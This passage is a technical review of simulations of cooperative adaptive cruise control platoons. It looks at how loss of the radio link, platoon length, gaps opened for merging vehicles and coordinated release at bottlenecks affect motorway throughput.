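If messages stop, a CACC car can still measure its gap, but it no longer receives the acceleration of the car ahead. With the control law and 1.0-second gap described earlier, if the car ahead brakes at 2 m/s² just as the radio fails, the follower is braking at only about 0.74 m/s² one second later. With the message, it would have been braking at 1.26 m/s². Cars behind it may have to brake harder than it does, because ACC at this gap is string unstable. The follower therefore has to return to the 1.5-second ACC gap.

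The extra road a platoon needs depends on whether one car's radio or the whole channel fails. If one car in the middle stops transmitting, only the car behind it may need a longer gap, and the platoon grows by 10 metres. If the whole channel fails, every follower reopens its gap, which in a platoon of ten takes 9 × 10 = 90 metres of road, enough for two human-driven cars. With the 0.6-second setting that most PATH test drivers favoured, the platoon would grow by 162 metres.

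The last car has to fall back the full 90 metres. If all the gaps open within 10 seconds, it must average 11 metres per second while the leader travels at 20, which could start a stop-and-go wave. Spreading the change over 45 seconds would reduce the difference to 2 metres per second, but the followers would spend longer at gaps that are unsafe without messages.

The project's final report, by Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2018), indicates what could happen if all messages were lost and cars fell back from CACC to ACC. With ACC in every car, a uniform motorway carried 1,962 vehicles per hour per lane, compared with 3,465 with CACC. At a merge with 1,500 vehicles per hour on the ramp, the figures were 1,791 and 2,934. Such a failure could thus cut the flow by about 40%, to below what human drivers alone achieve. The ACC figures are for traffic that always uses ACC, so they leave out the disturbance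 caused by the switch.

### Two simulations from 2018

The final report covers a four-lane motorway about 7 kilometres long with one on-ramp and one off-ramp. Liu and colleagues raised the share of CACC cars from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, with all-human traffic as the baseline. In the merging tests, they set the traffic entering the main road to its uniform-lane capacity, then added up to 1,500 vehicles per hour from the ramp and measured the flow for 30 minutes.

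*Unravelling effects of cooperative adaptive cruise control deactivation on traffic flow characteristics* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) modelled an 11-kilometre, four-lane road with a ramp at 8 kilometres and the same shares of CACC cars. In the model, drivers switch CACC off after a collision warning, before a difficult lane change, or to let another car in, merge or exit. Their time gap then grows from 0.6–1.1 seconds to the 1.4 seconds of manual driving. The main road started at 80% of its uniform capacity, and the ramp carried 400 to 1,600 vehicles per hour.

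| CACC share | Uniform road, Liu and colleagues | Uniform road, Xiao and colleagues | Merge before breakdown, Xiao and colleagues | Merge after breakdown, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,120 | 2,124 | 2,031 | 1,684 |
| 20% | 2,209 | 2,222 | 2,094 | 1,774 |
| 40% | 2,415 | 2,353 | 2,197 | 1,837 |
| 60% | 2,723 | 2,620 | 2,400 | 1,999 |
| 80% | 3,106 | 3,092 | 2,708 | 2,268 |
| 100% | 3,465 | 3,824 | 3,293 | 2,725 |

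In Xiao and colleagues' study, putting CACC in every car raises flow, measured in vehicles per hour per lane, by 80% over human traffic on a uniform road but by only 62% at a merge. Once a queue has formed, the merge carries 29% less traffic than the uniform road. The capacity drop is between 15% and 17% at every share of CACC cars, so CACC raises the flow but doesn't reduce the percentage lost when traffic breaks down.

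Liu and colleagues' merge shows a similar pattern. With 1,500 vehicles per hour on the ramp, throughput is 2% below uniform capacity in human traffic, 11% below it at a 40% CACC share and 15% below it at 100%. (The abstract gives a maximum loss of 13% and a top capacity of 3,080, which don't match the detailed results.)

In Xiao and colleagues' all-CACC traffic, 17.5% of the cars near the ramp were under manual control just before breakdown and 42.2% afterwards. Merging cars cause drivers to switch CACC off, and the longer gaps they then leave reduce the flow. The resulting jam sets off collision warnings, which make more drivers switch off. Drivers switched off fewer than 50 times per kilometre in five minutes at speeds above 80 km/h, compared with 100 to 200 times at around 30 km/h.

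The two studies are not independent, because they came from a collaboration between PATH and Delft University of Technology and use the same CACC following formula and driver gap settings. In both, a driver takes over for demanding lane changes. A self-driving CAV would not need this, so the results are probably too pessimistic about CAVs in that respect. But Xiao and colleagues also make the optimistic assumption that no message is ever lost or late.

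*The impact of cooperative adaptive cruise control on traffic-flow characteristics*, by Van Arem, Van Driel and Visser, had already found only a slight gain where four lanes narrow to three. The 2018 work added detail to that finding. More recent research has focused on controlling how vehicles approach the bottleneck.

### Shorter platoons

A limit on platoon length gives merging cars more openings. Liu and colleagues tested several limits in all-CACC traffic with 500 vehicles per hour on the on-ramp and another 500 leaving at the off-ramp. These are the flows per lane at the on-ramp:

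| Maximum platoon length | 1.0 second between platoons | 1.5 seconds between platoons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,105 | 2,809 |
| 10 | 3,371 | 3,084 |
| 15 | 3,465 | 3,235 |
| 20 | 3,201 | 3,312 |
| 25 | 2,824 | 3,364 |

Raising the platoon limit from 15 cars to 25 cuts throughput by 18% when platoons are 1.0 second apart, but increases it by 4% when they are 1.5 seconds apart. The size of the openings therefore matters as much as their number. At 30 metres per second, a 5-metre car in the middle of a 1.0-second opening has 12.5 metres on either side, compared with 20 metres in a 1.5-second opening. Liu and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 cars per platoon and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds between platoons. They used 10 cars and 1.5 seconds in their other tests because some of the ramps would be busier.

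Vehicle control can also limit platoon length. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) extrapolates from tests to estimate how long a platoon can be before accelerations exceed 3.3 m/s², and finds that controlling the spacing too precisely shortens the feasible platoon. A setting that saves road space between two cars may therefore prevent longer platoons.

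### Gaps opened on request

A platoon can stay long if it opens a gap when another vehicle needs one. In the running example, a CAV that joins from a ramp needs 29.2 metres of extra space. If the rear part of the platoon drives 2 metres per second slower, the gap takes about 15 seconds to open. The front part travels almost 300 metres in that time, so the request must arrive near the limit of the radio range. A human driver needs 49.2 metres, which takes 25 seconds to open while the front part travels almost 500 metres. An ordinary car can't send a request, so a roadside sensor would have to detect it.

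*HCOMC* (2025) tests cooperative merging on a two-lane road in mixed traffic. In one condition, with cooperative lane changes, traffic settled about 54% sooner after a merge than with a first-come, first-served rule or a game-theoretic method. The extra lane changes made traffic less stable before it settled. The area of slow traffic grew as the number of CAVs fell. Shorter recovery times should help at a busy ramp, but they don't measure how many more vehicles get through.

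Liu and colleagues measured throughput for some simpler remedies. With 40% CACC cars and 1,500 vehicles per hour on the ramp, the merge carried 2,152 vehicles per hour per lane. Putting radios in all the human-driven cars raised that to 2,340, and reserving a lane for CACC cars raised it to 2,306. Doing both raised it to 2,443, a gain of 14%. The radios help because a CACC car that has just merged can immediately follow any car at a short gap. They would also make cut-ins less harmful, since the car cutting in would transmit.

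### Controlling when platoons arrive

Even platoons that leave room for others can cause a jam if several arrive together. *Analysis and Design of Vehicle Platooning Operations on Mixed-Traffic Highways* (Jin, Čičić and colleagues, 2020) models platoons that arrive at random and share the road's capacity with other traffic. *Coordinating Vehicle Platoons for Highway Bottleneck Decongestion and Throughput Improvement* (Čičić, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proposes using slower platoons to hold back the traffic behind them until a bottleneck clears.

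Speed limits for CAVs can do something similar. In the simulation in *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* (2026), a queue from a lane closure downstream reached a merge and blocked the ramp. The ramp filled with 170 vehicles and overflowed for 44 minutes. Slowing the CAVs upstream prevented the overflow. With a controller that relied on one estimate of the CAV share, the ramp queue still reached 56 vehicles, while a controller that allowed for uncertainty in the traffic mix kept it below 20.

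*Probe-and-Release Coordination of Platoons at Highway Bottlenecks with Unknown Parameters* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the controller doesn't know the road's capacity. The bottleneck is the junction of Interstate 210 and State Route 134 near Los Angeles, where two lanes and five lanes merge into six. Half the vehicles are CAVs. In the simulation, up to 9 vehicles at the bottleneck can all leave within 10 seconds. Above that number, the outflow rises more slowly, peaking at an average of 14 vehicles per 10 seconds when about 17 are waiting. With a longer queue, it drops by 25%, to 10.5.

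The road can handle 12 vehicles arriving every 10 seconds if they are evenly spaced. But if a few platoons arrive together and push the queue past 17 vehicles, only 10.5 vehicles leave every 10 seconds. The queue then grows by 1.5 vehicles every 10 seconds, or 540 an hour, and can't clear until demand falls.

To prevent this, the controller needs to know how quickly outflow rises with the queue (the slope $\alpha$), the highest outflow $F_{\max}$, the reduced outflow after breakdown and the size of the random variation $\varepsilon_{\max}$. It learns them by experiment:

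1. It holds CAVs back, then lets enough of them through to bring the queue to between 9 and 13 vehicles. The outflow gives an estimate of $\alpha$.
2. It repeats this with 13 to 20 vehicles, a range known to contain the critical queue. The highest outflow it observes becomes $F_{\max}$.
3. It deliberately overloads the bottleneck with 20 to 30 vehicles. The average outflow gives the reduced capacity, and half the spread between the readings gives $\varepsilon_{\max}$.
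4. It calculates the critical queue and tries to keep the real queue there.

In the published settings, the controller takes three readings at each level and clears the queue after each one. Probing takes 8 minutes, the release takes 54.5 minutes and a final clearing period takes 8.5 minutes before the cycle repeats. New readings change the running averages gradually, and the controller resets the two maximum values every 12 hours, so it can adapt when conditions change.

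The critical queue is

$$x_c = x_{\text{clean}} + \frac{F_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\max}-x_{\text{clean}}}{\alpha} = 9+\frac{16-2-9}{0.65} \approx 16.7,$$

where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the queue that can leave completely within one interval. During the release, the controller predicts the queue $\hat x$ and outflow $\hat f$ for the time when vehicles now entering the road will reach the bottleneck. If $A$ human-driven vehicles have just entered, it aims to send

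$$b = x_c - \hat x + \hat f - A$$

When 12 vehicles are waiting, 11 are leaving and 4 human drivers are on the way, about 12 CAVs are sent with them. When 20 are waiting, only 10.5 leave, and 3 CAVs are sent.

The controller gives the other CAVs a lower speed. Over the 1,680-metre approach, driving at 21 instead of 25 metres per second delays arrival by about 10 seconds. The waiting CAVs all use one lane so that they don't block the others. The controller may have to split a platoon to send the right number, which gives up a short gap between vehicles.

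By day, coordination cut the average travel time by 16%, from 149.6 seconds to 126.1. At night, when there was less traffic, it cut the average from 86.0 seconds to 84.7. A controller trained by reinforcement learning did slightly better, at 121.3 seconds by day and 82.8 at night, but it needed about 60,000 samples to learn the task, compared with 30 for probe-and-release. It also took 4.6 hours to adjust to a change between day and night, while probe-and-release took 2.0 hours.

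The throughput gain is much less certain. Gao and colleagues calculate that probe-and-release can keep queues bounded at an average demand of up to 10.77 vehicles per 10 seconds, compared with 10.5 for uncoordinated arrivals that may already have caused a breakdown. This is a gain of 2.6%, from 3,780 to 3,877 vehicles per hour. The figure is a cautious theoretical bound, and a controller that always held the queue at its critical length could in principle gain up to 33%. Average demand in the steady-traffic test was only 7.2 vehicles per 10 seconds, which either system can serve in the long run, so the shorter travel times there come from smaller queues rather than a higher long-run flow.

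The guarantee also requires human traffic to stay low enough for the CAVs to control the queue, and its outflow must not vary too much. In the example, the variance must be below 1.21, but the paper gives it as 1.42 in one place and 1.08 in another, so it is unclear whether the simulated road meets the condition. The capacities are also low for six lanes, at 840 vehicles per hour per lane before breakdown. The model treats traffic from the joining road as random variation, so the counts may omit much of that traffic.

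### When faster platoons reduce total throughput

A platoon can pass a ramp at full speed and be far downstream before the queue behind it forms. In the running example, a platoon of ten CAVs that does not open a gap for a merging CAV saves about 1.5 seconds for each car that would have been behind the gap, or at most 13 seconds in total. If the failed merge triggers a breakdown, the loss is far greater. At a 40% CACC share, flow at Xiao and colleagues' merge drops by 360 vehicles per hour per lane, or 24 vehicles a minute across four lanes.

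A traffic breakdown can reduce throughput by more than CACC has added. At a 60% CACC share, the merge carries 1,999 vehicles per hour per lane after a breakdown, compared with 2,031 before a breakdown when all drivers are human. At shares up to 60%, platoons lower total throughput if they cause a breakdown that would not otherwise have happened.

When few cars use CACC, they bring little benefit to offset this risk. In the Delft team's runs for the final report, with 2,000 vehicles per hour in each main lane and 1,200 on the ramp, replacing 20% of human-driven vehicles with CACC cars raised the average delay by 9%. On a model of State Route 99 near Sacramento, the same share left total travel time almost unchanged, while 100% CACC cut it by 24%.

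A high share of CACC cars can reduce throughput at exits. When a quarter of the traffic wanted to leave at the off-ramp, the road in Liu and colleagues' study carried 1,962 vehicles per hour per lane with human drivers, 2,122 with 60% CACC cars and only 1,864 with 100%. The lanes were so full that exiting cars couldn't reach the right-hand lane without forcing their way in. Starting the lane changes 3 kilometres before the exit instead of 1.5, and staying in CACC while looking for a gap, raised the share of traffic that could leave without causing a breakdown. In all-CACC traffic, that share rose from between 5% and 10% to between 15% and 20%.

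Counting vehicles only on the motorway can miss such losses. At an 80% share with restricted entry, traffic in the three reserved lanes flowed freely and total throughput was slightly higher than with open entry, but the right-hand lane and the ramp jammed. Liu and colleagues warn that the ramp queue could spill into nearby streets, where a motorway detector would not register it.

Forming a platoon can also disrupt surrounding traffic before its members save any time. Du, Washburn and Narasimhan (2024), in *Sequential Synchronization Control Scheme for Freeway Truck Platooning Formation*, found that forming truck platoons improved the surrounding flow when many vehicles were CAVs and traffic was no heavier than service level C, the third of six grades from free flow to breakdown. In heavier traffic, trucks not yet in a platoon would do better to wait until traffic eases.
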